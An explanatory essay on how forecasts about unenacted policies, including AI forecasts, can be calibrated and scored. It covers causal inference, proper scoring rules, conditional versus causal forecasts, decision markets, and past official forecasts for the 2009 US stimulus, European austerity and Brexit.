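# Calibration of AI forecasts about the effects of policies never enacted

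## What would it mean for a forecast about an unenacted policy to be calibrated?

Governments usually want to know what a policy will do before they adopt it. Economists in ministries and budget offices have answered such questions with statistical models for decades, and officials now also put them to AI models, which will produce a figure and a range for almost any proposal. Statisticians call a forecaster *calibrated* when stated probabilities agree with what happens: of all the events that the forecaster gave a 70% chance, about 70% occur. Checking this takes outcomes, and an unenacted policy has none. (An unenacted policy is one that somebody proposed or imagined but that never came into force in the place and at the scale in question.)

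Suppose Congress is considering a voucher that would give every adult in the United States between 20 and 60 $1,500 toward a job-training course of their choice, and asks how it would change average yearly earnings after two years. A forecaster, human or AI, predicts that earnings would rise by $400, with an 80% chance that the true gain lies between $0 and $800. Congress then votes the voucher down. Two years later, the statistical agencies publish average earnings, but for a country without vouchers. Those figures, and any published later, are compatible with the voucher having been able to produce a gain of $400, no gain, or a loss.

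### The missing outcome

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave this difficulty its usual name, the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. In notation that Holland took from the statistician Donald Rubin, a unit u (a person, a school, a plot of land) can receive a treatment t or an alternative c, often just the absence of t. Each unit has two *potential outcomes*, Yₜ(u) with the treatment and Y_c(u) without it, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u). The problem is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so one of them is always a *counterfactual*, the result of a choice that nobody made.

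So passing the voucher would not have settled the matter either. It would have revealed earnings with the voucher and hidden earnings without it.

Laboratory scientists often get around the problem by assuming that everything else stays the same. If the light was off a moment ago and only the switch has moved, the switch turned it on. A before-and-after comparison of a whole economy needs the same assumption, which fails if a recession begins in between. Statisticians more often estimate an average effect across many people instead of the effect on one. They assign the treatment at random within a large population, so that the people who get it resemble those who do not, and subtract one group's mean from the other's. Random assignment matters because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Suppose a voucher adds $400 to anyone's earnings, and the people who choose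 to use one would have earned $2,000 more than everyone else anyway. Comparing users with non-users then gives $2,400, which is a fair forecast of the earnings gap between them but overstates the voucher's effect by $2,000.

This approach is hard to apply to a national policy because it needs many units and there is only one nation. A lottery among individuals can show how a voucher affects its holder when most other people go without, but not how course fees or trained workers' wages would change if everybody had one.

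Forecasts can sometimes be scored even when outcomes are missing. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) proves that an analyst can estimate how well a model predicts outcomes, including how calibrated it is, under a treatment that many people in the data never received, if three conditions hold. *Consistency* means that the treated people's outcomes are the ones this treatment produces, with no hidden variants of it in the data. *Exchangeability* means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got treated is unrelated to how they would have fared. *Positivity* means that every kind of person had some chance of treatment. One of the paper's estimators weights each treated person by the inverse of that chance, so someone who had a one-in-four chance counts as four people. If a policy was never enacted, that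 chance is zero for everyone and there are no treated people to weight.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration still has a definite meaning for policies that were never enacted. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% interval for the effect of each of a hundred rejected proposals. The forecaster would be calibrated on that set if about eighty of the intervals contained the effect the proposal would have had if it had passed. The share of true effects that fall inside their intervals is called the *coverage*, and 80% intervals should have 80% coverage. An analyst can try to measure coverage for enacted policies. Forecasts about unenacted policies also have a true coverage, but nobody can observe it.

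The definition applies to all hundred forecasts taken together. If the voucher's true effect were $900, outside the stated interval, that would prove very little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in five. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the observations. They distinguish it from *sharpness*, the narrowness of the forecast distributions, which can be measured without knowing any outcomes. In their view, a good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

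Their simulations show why sharpness matters. Each one draws a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. For policy forecasts, μ could stand for everything knowable in advance about a programme. An ideal forecaster knows μ and gives 80% intervals about 2.6 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always quotes the long-run distribution, with 80% intervals about 3.6 units wide. Both forecasters' intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, but the climatological forecaster gives the same forecast for every programme and so can't help a legislature choose between them.

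Gneiting and colleagues also discuss a more troubling case from the meteorological literature. A master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One always centres the forecast half a standard deviation too high, another centres it equally far too low, and the third centres it correctly but makes it too wide. No individual forecast is right, but the errors nearly cancel when the forecasts are pooled, and observed frequencies differ from stated probabilities by at most about a third of a percentage point. An AI model could similarly be too confident about training programmes and too cautious about tax credits. Its 80% intervals might contain the outcome exactly 80% of the time overall, but a minister who asked only about training would still get intervals that were too narrow.

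### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For yes-or-no questions the common choice is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Say a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a certain programme raises earnings. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it does not, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add up the squared gaps for both answers and reverse the sign, which gives −0.18 and −0.98 here and ranks forecasters in the same order.)

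The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The choice of p affects only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome o, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

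The incentive works only if somebody eventually computes the score. A forecaster who is sure that Congress will reject the voucher risks nothing by giving a very narrow interval for its effect.

Earnings effects are amounts, and for amounts the counterpart is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the result is at most y, let x be the result, and let 1{y ≥ x} equal 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Then, in the version where lower is better,

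CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

The integral adds up the Brier scores for whether the result exceeds each possible threshold. In the right-hand form, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, so the score is the average distance between forecast and result, minus half the average distance between two draws. Suppose the forecast gives even odds to a gain of $0 and a gain of $400, and the result is $100. The average distance to the result is (100 + 300)/2 = $200. Two draws differ by $400 half the time, so their average distance is also $200. The CRPS is therefore 200 − 200/2 = $100.

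Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS is in the units of the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. They also give a closed formula for bell-shaped forecasts. If the voucher forecast is a bell curve centred on $400 with an 80% interval from $0 to $800, and we could observe a result of $100, the CRPS would be about $180. With the same centre, an 80% interval from $350 to $450 would score $278, and a single figure of $400 would score $300. An extremely wide interval, from −$1,600 to $2,400, would do worse still, at about $388.

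A score also depends on how predictable the questions were. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the set, so a good average on well-studied programmes is not directly comparable with an average on unfamiliar ones.

### How many cases a test needs

If a forecaster's intervals have a true coverage of 80%, the share of results they contain in a test on n independent studies will vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 4 percentage points for 100 studies and about 9 for 20. A forecaster whose intervals contain 14 results out of 20 may well be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated one would do that badly or worse about one time in five. A test needs roughly 140 studies to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that true coverage is 70% rather than 80%, at the usual 5% significance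 level.

The requirement that cases be independent is hard to meet. A trial that reports five outcomes for the same people does not supply five independent cases, because whatever surprised the forecaster about one outcome probably affected the others. If 100 results come from 20 trials, five from each, and the hits and misses within a trial have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 33 independent results, and the standard error is 7 points.

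Sampling error in trials can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident to a scorer who ignores it. Suppose a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80% intervals for the *true* effects, and each trial's standard error equals the forecast's standard deviation. Only about 64% of the trials' estimates will land inside the intervals. Forecasters can avoid this by deciding beforehand whether an interval is for the true effect or the published estimate, and widening it to account for sampling error in the second case.

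### Four grades of "never enacted"

Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, sorts policy questions by how far they go beyond past experience. An analyst may evaluate a past policy, predict the effects of a known policy in a new environment, or forecast the effects of a policy nobody has ever experienced, which Heckman says policy analysts must do daily. A slightly finer division helps forecasters, because a policy can be "never enacted" to four different degrees.

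*Enacted elsewhere.* Germany moved its training for the unemployed to vouchers in 2003 and spent more than 6.5 billion euros on voucher-funded programmes that year. Doerr, Fitzenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Employment and Earnings Effects of Awarding Training Vouchers in Germany*, compared recipients over four years with similar people who were still out of work. Recipients did worse for a long time, partly because people in training search less for jobs. After four years they had a small gain in employment and none in earnings, though those without a vocational degree did better. The German programme differed from the American proposal in ways that could matter. German caseworkers set the aim and content of each course, and they were told to award a voucher only where they expected a better than 70% chance of a job after training.

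The Swiss government tried adult-education vouchers at small scale in January 2006, when it posted vouchers worth 200, 750 or 1,500 francs to 2,437 people chosen at random. *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2011) reports that 18.4% of recipients used them, for courses averaging 42 hours. It found no significant average effect on earnings a year later, though the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a small gain. This trial is closer to the American proposal in one respect, since it covered ordinary adults and not only the unemployed. But 2,437 vouchers are too few to move course fees or change what employers offer. What Works Growth, a British evidence centre that drew on the Swiss trial because there was no British one, warned that vouchers might crowd out courses that firms would have provided free.

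A universal training voucher has been enacted in part, in that the United States already subsidises some of what it would cover. Under the Workforce Investment Act, it gave some jobseekers individual accounts to spend with approved training providers. Since July 1, 2026, students have also been able to use Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students in financial need, for short job training. The U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026) describes the scheme as the first of its kind at federal level and as limited to programmes of 8 to 15 weeks. Its results will be relevant to a wider voucher, but they will cover only people and courses that met the eligibility rules.

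A voucher that paid every adult's full wages for a year of retraining once a decade would have no close precedent. A forecaster would have to combine separate estimates, such as how people respond to free tuition, how much a year of schooling adds to pay, and how employers cover a year-long absence. There may be good evidence for each estimate but none for the combination.

The $1,500 voucher draws on the first three grades, and the precedents conflict. The German and Swiss results suggest an earnings effect near zero. So does a 1970s American experiment, summarised by Doerr and colleagues, in which training subsidies of 50% or 100% for needy parents raised enrolment but not earnings. But Doerr and colleagues also cite a large evaluation of the Workforce Investment Act accounts that found sizeable long-run earnings gains for adults with poor work histories, though the evaluators advise caution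 about that result. A forecaster who centres on $400 is leaning toward this last study and should be able to defend that choice.

### Scoring where the truth is available

Every available way to check such forecasts involves scoring the forecaster on cases where the truth can be known, then arguing that the score carries over to the case where it cannot. The scoring is mostly arithmetic, and most of the doubt is about whether the score carries over.

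*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) addresses this problem for epidemic models, which often project hospital admissions under several levels of vaccination that never quite come about. It separates two reasons why a projection can differ from what later happened: the world may have departed from the scenario, or the model may have been wrong about the scenario. Only the model's error matters for judging its advice, but the two differences can cancel each other out. Suppose a model projects average earnings of $60,000 with the voucher, the voucher is voted down, and earnings without it are exactly $60,000. The forecast looks perfect, but if earnings with the voucher would have been $60,400, it was $400 too low.

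Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to evaluate forecasts whose scenarios did not occur. The first scores only the scenarios that came close to reality. The second reruns each model under the conditions that did occur in many places, and fits how its error changes with those conditions. The third uses those places to estimate what would have happened under the original scenario. They tested all three on simulated epidemics in 50 locations, where they knew the right answer because they had written the true model. Scoring the nearest scenario gave systematically biased results. Fitting the errors reproduced the true error distribution in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing observations did so in 10. The test conditions were favorable, with perfectly measured data and forecasting models of roughly the right form. The two better methods also need the policy to vary from place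 to place, as it does with a partly enacted scheme, so they would not work for a voucher that no place has adopted.

Policy forecasts can be checked against a few sources of evidence. Official statistics supply outcomes for forecasts about the economy and about policies that governments did adopt. Occasionally, a government adopts a policy that economists had modelled while it was still hypothetical, so their prediction can be compared with the result. Randomised trials supply treatment effects, which analysts can use to test both non-randomised statistical methods and AI models that predict the trial's result. Simulated worlds supply outcomes both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) copies a saved strategy game, changes one civilisation's government or treasury in the copy, plays it on, and scores AI forecasts against what happens there. The counterfactual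 is fully visible in the game, but the fixed rules and simple programmed opponents make it very different from an American labour market.

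## Does a forecast of what follows a policy say what the policy would cause?

AI systems now predict ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a contest with questions such as what a stock price or an interest rate will be on a given date. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the best AI systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

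Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with today's systems requires statistical extrapolation. The institute lists the same caveat. But bots have also nearly caught up with people who answered the same questions at about the same time. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten bots by 1.25 points per question in early 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

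A limitation that matters more for policy advice is that entrants receive the current market price on ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, whereas an official asking about a proposed training voucher usually has no such price to supply. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten the market price.

### Conditional questions

Policy advice requires *conditional* forecasts of what will happen if the government adopts the policy and what will happen if it doesn't. One reason is that a plain forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. For example, a forecast of rising Covid cases may lead officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends conditional forecasts to avoid this problem.

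Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely grasp the concept. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that the models probably still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

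In a newer study, Lee and colleagues paused eight games of the strategy game Freeciv and continued each one 1,000 times from that point, so they knew how often any event followed any other. They asked 24 AI models for the probability of an event, then told them one true fact about the game's future and asked again. Where the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average their second answers were no better than their first. The second answers had the same average squared error as forecasts that were all 34 percentage points off. A baseline that ignored the new fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games did better than every model, at about 25 points.

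The models did poorly partly because they didn't know Freeciv well, since they also did worse than base rates on many ordinary questions about the game. Lee and colleagues also ran most of them at their lowest reasoning settings. Stronger evidence that the models struggle with conditionals is that giving them a relevant fact didn't improve their forecasts on average.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

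Even a perfect conditional forecast would not show a government what its policy would cause. This forecast, P(Y|X), is the probability of an outcome Y in worlds where a government happens to adopt policy X. A government deciding whether to adopt X needs the *causal* forecast, written P(Y|do(X)) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, which is the probability of Y if somebody steps in and sets the policy, leaving everything before it as it was. The two forecasts can differ because whatever led to the policy's adoption may also affect the outcome. For the same reason, voucher users can out-earn non-users by more than the voucher adds to their earnings.

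*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example from AI policy. Its author asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. Its forecast was 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. A reader who took these for causal forecasts would conclude that a pause makes such an event almost eight times as likely.

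The model's explanation was different. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing and described a world with one as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". According to this explanation, only an alarming event could lead a Congress and a president who opposed such laws to enact one, and such an event would also make large damages likely. Human forecasters reason the same way. In *Forecasting*, a staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute writes that participants in its studies, when told to assume a policy, also considered what the policy's adoption would imply about the rest of the world.

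An invented case shows how far apart the two kinds of forecast can be. Suppose a shock has a 5% chance of occurring. Lawmakers pass a pause with probability 40% after a shock and 1% otherwise. Without the law, the risk of disaster is 60% after a shock and 6% otherwise. The law cuts both risks by a third, to 40% and 4%. In 10,000 such worlds, the expected numbers are:

| | Worlds with the law | Disasters among them | Worlds without the law | Disasters among them |
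|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 200 | 80 | 300 | 180 |
| No shock | 95 | 4 | 9,405 | 564 |
| All | 295 | 84 | 9,705 | 744 |

The bottom row gives the conditional forecasts, which are about 28% with the law and 8% without it. The causal forecasts apply each choice to all 10,000 worlds. If every world had the law, disaster would strike 40% of the 500 worlds with a shock and 4% of the other 9,500, for a total of 580, or 5.8%. If no world had it, disaster would strike 300 of the worlds with a shock and 570 of the others, for a total of 870, or 8.7%. The law therefore prevents a third of disasters, even though the conditional forecast of disaster is more than three times as high with the law as without it.

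The two calculations differ only in their weights. Let z stand for whether there was a shock:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) P(z|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) P(z)

The conditional forecast weights shocks by their 68% frequency where the law passed, while the causal forecast uses their overall frequency of 5%.

The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. If Congress is more willing to fund training vouchers when the economy is growing, earnings will be higher in scenarios where it funds them, even if the vouchers have no effect.

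Scoring does not correct the error. If the law passes, a forecaster who said 28% can expect a penalty of about 0.20 under the Brier score, and one who gave the causal figure of 5.8% can expect about 0.25. The score rewards an honest answer to the question as asked, which was about worlds where the law passes. Training an AI model on resolved questions of this kind would therefore teach it to forecast 28%.

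### Why so few of these forecasts get a score

A forecast that assumes a policy is enacted usually can't be scored. If each proposal has a 1.5% chance of passing, the chance Claude Opus 5 gave the pause, then 1,000 conditional questions about such proposals will yield about 15 results. Collecting 140 results, roughly the number needed to distinguish 80% coverage from 70%, would require more than 9,000 proposals. Nearly every forecast that assumes the policy is rejected can be scored, so a forecaster could build an excellent record on conditional questions almost entirely by predicting the status quo.

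The few results available are also unrepresentative. In the invented case, two-thirds of the worlds where the law passes have had a shock. A forecaster who did well in those worlds would have shown skill mainly at forecasting what happens after a shock, which would be little help to a minister considering the same law in a year without one.

### Decision markets

Economists encountered both problems before AI forecasters existed. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, where people bet on what would follow each option a decision maker is considering. Once the decision maker chooses, the market refunds bets on the other options. Hanson later called government by such markets *futarchy*.

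The prices are conditional forecasts, so they can mislead in the same way as the 62%. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), cites a market that put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have feared that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes with Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

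A second problem is that the refunds leave forecasts about rejected options unscored. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting A's forecast. The expert does better by also pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the expert earns money for the correction.

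Market prices can mislead even when every trader is honest. In an example from Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price, and traders may learn which kind of coin B is before then. Coin A is the better choice given what is known now, but a bet on B carries almost no risk, because if B turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, traders bid B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

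In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this bias arises only when information can emerge after traders set the prices and before the decision. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the time of each decision just beforehand. A company board could probably do this. But forecasts about a bill often come months before the vote, and a recession or an accident in the meantime can change both the bill's chance of passing and what happens afterwards.

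### Letting chance decide

A decision maker can solve both problems by sometimes choosing at random. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, every option has some probability d of being drawn, and the decision maker divides the score for the drawn option by d. Suppose the manager will hire the favoured developer with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. A forecast about the second developer is scored only one time in 20, but that score is multiplied by 20. Its expected score is 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the ordinary score, the same as if the manager were certain to hire that developer, so the expert no longer gains by steering the choice.

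The lottery also makes the conditional forecast causal. If a draw alone decides whether a law passes, shocks are as common in worlds with the law as in worlds without it.

Chen and colleagues prove that every scoring scheme of this kind needs the randomness. If two sets of forecasts differ only about an option that the decision maker will never choose, no outcome can show which set is right, so no score can favour the right one. The same problem applies to forecasts about a policy with no chance of adoption.

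The remedy requires the decision maker to sometimes take the option that looks worse, which Chen and colleagues concede is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who wants the faster developer. Scores are also divided by the chance of choosing the option, so a 0.1% chance multiplies them by 1,000, and the largest possible payment to forecasters grows without limit as that chance shrinks. AI models don't need to be paid, but the weights still make the test noisy. Over 1,000 decisions with a 1% chance each of taking the unlikely option, the record on that option would depend on about ten results, each counted 100 times.

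Dynomight suggests a way to randomise only a few decisions. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die, and on 19 of the numbers refunds all bets and decides as usual. On the last number, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. A legislature seems unlikely to use this method for a national pause on AI training. The same post also proposes taking bets on the results of a hundred expensive randomised trials, funding five of them at random to settle the bets, and using the predictions to choose more to fund from the rest. An agency could try this with AI forecasts of pilot programmes, though five trials would be too few to reveal much about calibration.

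### Narrow votes

When a legislature passes or rejects a measure by one vote, the result may be almost random, depending on something like who was ill that day. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of a market whose bets count only if an election is nearly tied. Economists use similar reasoning when they compare places where a referendum narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. An official could likewise ask an AI model what will happen if a bill passes by a handful of votes, and what will happen if it fails by a handful.

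Comparing narrow victories with narrow defeats works better for referendums than for legislatures, where party leaders count likely votes beforehand and often withdraw a bill that is about to lose. Narrow defeats in legislatures are therefore rare and may differ from narrow victories in other ways. Dynomight adds that a close result can itself have effects, for instance if the losing candidate's supporters riot.

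A close vote is also evidence about the world in which it happens. In the invented case, a vote on the pause would seldom be close unless there had been a shock. If shocks preceded two-thirds of the close votes, the risk of disaster after a close vote would be 28% with the law and 42% without it. That comparison is causal and has the right sign. But the law lowers the risk by 14 percentage points in those worlds and by only 2.9 on average across all worlds, so a minister who relied on the comparison in ordinary times would greatly overestimate the law's effect. Also, a proposal with a 1.5% chance of passing will rarely get as far as a close vote.

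### Asking for the causal forecast

The easiest approach is to ask an AI model for the causal forecast directly. FutureSearch sells a tool that does this, and says it gives causal answers when four conditions hold: a specific person is making the decision, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. (FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a separate tool for conditions the user doesn't control.) These four conditions make sense given the problems with decision markets. If the forecaster already knows what the decider knows, the forecaster can learn little about the world from the choice. If the decision is imminent, little can happen before it is made, and if it is hard to reverse, a "no" is unlikely to be changed to a "yes" a month later.

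FutureSearch adds a prompt that instructs the model to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and let other people react. Including those reactions avoids an objection in *Forecasting* that a forecaster who holds all else equal describes a world that cannot occur. A causal forecast only has to hold fixed what came before the policy. The essay's other objection, that nobody can score such a forecast, still applies.

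FutureSearch's evidence for the method is thin. The company points to its forecaster's record on ordinary questions, and judges from the model's reasoning that the causal version works about as well as a great human adviser. It reports no test against randomised trials or any other known effects. Its main application is grantmaking, where a single funder reviews an application and decides whether to fund it. In Congress, hundreds of people decide, outsiders don't know what those people know, and a bill that fails one year can return the next. FutureSearch says that it did not fix the training-pause example.

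Alexander also relays a proposal to build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the invented case, a forecaster would give the risk of disaster for each combination of law and shock, then average over shocks, weighting each by its overall probability, as in the second formula above. A real case has more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI user would pay only somewhat more for them.

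The result depends on choosing the right variables. Dynomight points out that they must include everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, and nothing that the policy itself influences. Holding the amount of AI training fixed, for example, would remove the main way a pause could reduce risk. Variables that are only roughly right don't help much either. If the forecaster's definition of a shock catches only half of the shocks, averaging gives a 23% risk with the law and 8% without it, compared with 28% and 8% originally. The improvement is small because about half of the enactments that seem to have followed no shock did follow one.

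More specific conditions also make the scoring problem worse, since each combination of policy and conditions is rarer than the policy alone. Alexander writes that at least one company already tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute has turned to simulated worlds for a first test.

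## How accurate have official economic policy forecasts been?

Governments have published economic forecasts for decades, and statisticians have since recorded the outcomes. But each outcome tests two things at once. A forecast of what will happen under a new policy combines a *baseline forecast*, of what would happen if policy did not change, with an estimate of the policy's effect. Therefore:

error in the forecast outcome = error in the baseline + error in the effect

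Published statistics reveal only the left-hand side.

In January 2009, two advisers to President-elect Barack Obama, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, projected US unemployment with and without a stimulus of slightly over $775 billion. For the end of 2010, they expected about 8.8% without the stimulus and 7.0% with it. Congress passed a stimulus of roughly that size in February. Unemployment peaked at 10.1% and was 9.6% in August 2010 (Senate Finance Committee, 2010), and it was still about that high at the end of the year. So unemployment with the stimulus was higher than Romer and Bernstein had projected without it.

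Opponents took this as proof that the stimulus had failed. *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday, Unemployment Rate Remains at 10 Percent* (2010) is a typical example. But the projection missed by 2.6 percentage points in total, and many combinations of baseline error and effect error add up to 2.6:

| True effect of the stimulus | Unemployment without it | Baseline error | Effect error |
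|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Lowered unemployment by 1.8 points, as projected | 11.4% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Lowered unemployment by 3 points | 12.6% | 3.8 | −1.2 |

The unemployment figures fit all three rows equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence about the baseline. Some private forecasters expected unemployment to go as high as 11% without a stimulus. If 11% was right for the end of 2010, the stimulus lowered unemployment by 1.4 points, and the error in the baseline accounts for 2.2 of the forecast's 2.6 points of error.

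Romer and Bernstein also gave a range for the effect itself, 3.3 to 4.1 million jobs. Nobody could check that range by counting jobs. The law required some funding recipients to report how many jobs they had created or kept, but a contractor who hires an electrician can't know whether the electrician would have found other work. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, had to comment on those reports. Its *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* gives a second estimate of the effect, based on recorded spending and on estimates of the law's other effects.

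### Errors that grow with the size of the policy

Economists can sometimes separate errors in the baseline from errors in a policy's assumed effect when many countries adopt different amounts of the same policy. Suppose forecasters assume a *fiscal multiplier* of 0.5, meaning that every euro of spending cuts or tax rises lowers GDP by 50 cents. One country cuts by 1% of its GDP and another by 3%, and both baselines are one point too optimistic. If the multiplier is 0.5, each country ends up one point below its forecast. If it is 1.5, the first ends up two points below and the second four. The baseline error is the same in both countries, so it doesn't affect the difference between their shortfalls. In the second case, two extra points of cuts produce two extra points of shortfall, a ratio of 1, so the assumed multiplier was too low by 1.

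Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied this idea to European countries in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). For each country they took the error in the forecast of GDP growth over two years and compared it with the budget tightening that forecasters expected at the start:

growth error = α + β × forecast tightening + ε

α captures the error common to all countries, and ε is the remaining error for each country. They used planned tightening because actual tightening may respond to growth, for instance when a government abandons its cuts in a recession. For 2010–11 they estimated β at −1.095, with a standard error of 0.255. Each additional 1% of GDP in planned tightening was associated with GDP about 1.1% lower than forecast, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%.

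The result held up when CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, repeated the calculation with growth figures available in October 2015. Its estimate for 2010–11 was slightly larger in magnitude, at −1.3. But it found coefficients close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. CPB suggests this may be because the crisis was ending or because IMF forecasters had learned from their mistakes.

The method depends on baseline errors being unrelated to the size of the cuts, and there is good reason to doubt that. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes its own forecasts, examined its errors in *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*. It found little evidence that underestimating the effect of budget cuts had contributed much. A bigger source of error was its repeated assumption that the euro crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth fell furthest short of the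 forecasts in European countries where investors demanded more interest on government debt than the forecasters had assumed. Those governments were also under the most pressure to make cuts, so the regression may count damage from the debt crisis as an effect of the cuts. According to CPB, the OECD also argued that Blanchard and Leigh's result depended on including Greece.

The size of the true multiplier is also disputed. The regression estimates only the gap between the true multiplier and the one forecasters assumed, so finding the true figure requires knowing the assumed one. Blanchard and Leigh took it to be 0.5, which put the true multiplier well above 1. Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018), in *What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis*, calculated the assumed multiplier from European Commission forecasts. For countries with excessive deficits, the Commission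 had published one growth forecast without further cuts and another with the cuts it recommended. They divided the difference in growth by the difference in cuts to get the multiplier the Commission's forecasters had used. It averaged about 1/4 in 2009–11 and about 2/3 in 2012–15. In the second half of 2009, 18 of these forecasts assumed only about 0.1 on average.

With those starting points, Górnicka and colleagues estimate that the true multiplier stayed below 1 even at the height of the crisis, but they agree with Blanchard and Leigh that forecasters had underestimated the harm from cuts. That conclusion seems fairly safe for the Commission's early forecasts, some of which assumed that cuts would do almost no harm. The claim that each euro of cuts reduced output by well over a euro has much weaker support.

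### Brexit and the moving estimate of an effect

In May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on European Union membership, HM Treasury forecast that a vote to leave would push the economy into recession. It predicted that GDP would be 3.6% smaller than after a vote to remain and that about 500,000 more people would be unemployed. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the analysis and called the estimates reasonable. The forecast was the milder of two scenarios, which a statement to the House of Commons reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2016) labelled a "shock" and a "severe shock".

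After Britain voted to leave the EU, there was no recession over the next two years and unemployment fell, so the Treasury was plainly wrong about what would happen. Its forecast of the vote's effect was less wrong than that suggests, because an economy that would otherwise have grown by 4% still grows if it loses 2%. In a later study, Born and colleagues compared Britain with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had moved like Britain's before the vote, and estimated that the vote had reduced GDP by 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018. If so, the Treasury was right that the vote would reduce GDP but overstated the loss by a factor of roughly one and a half to two.

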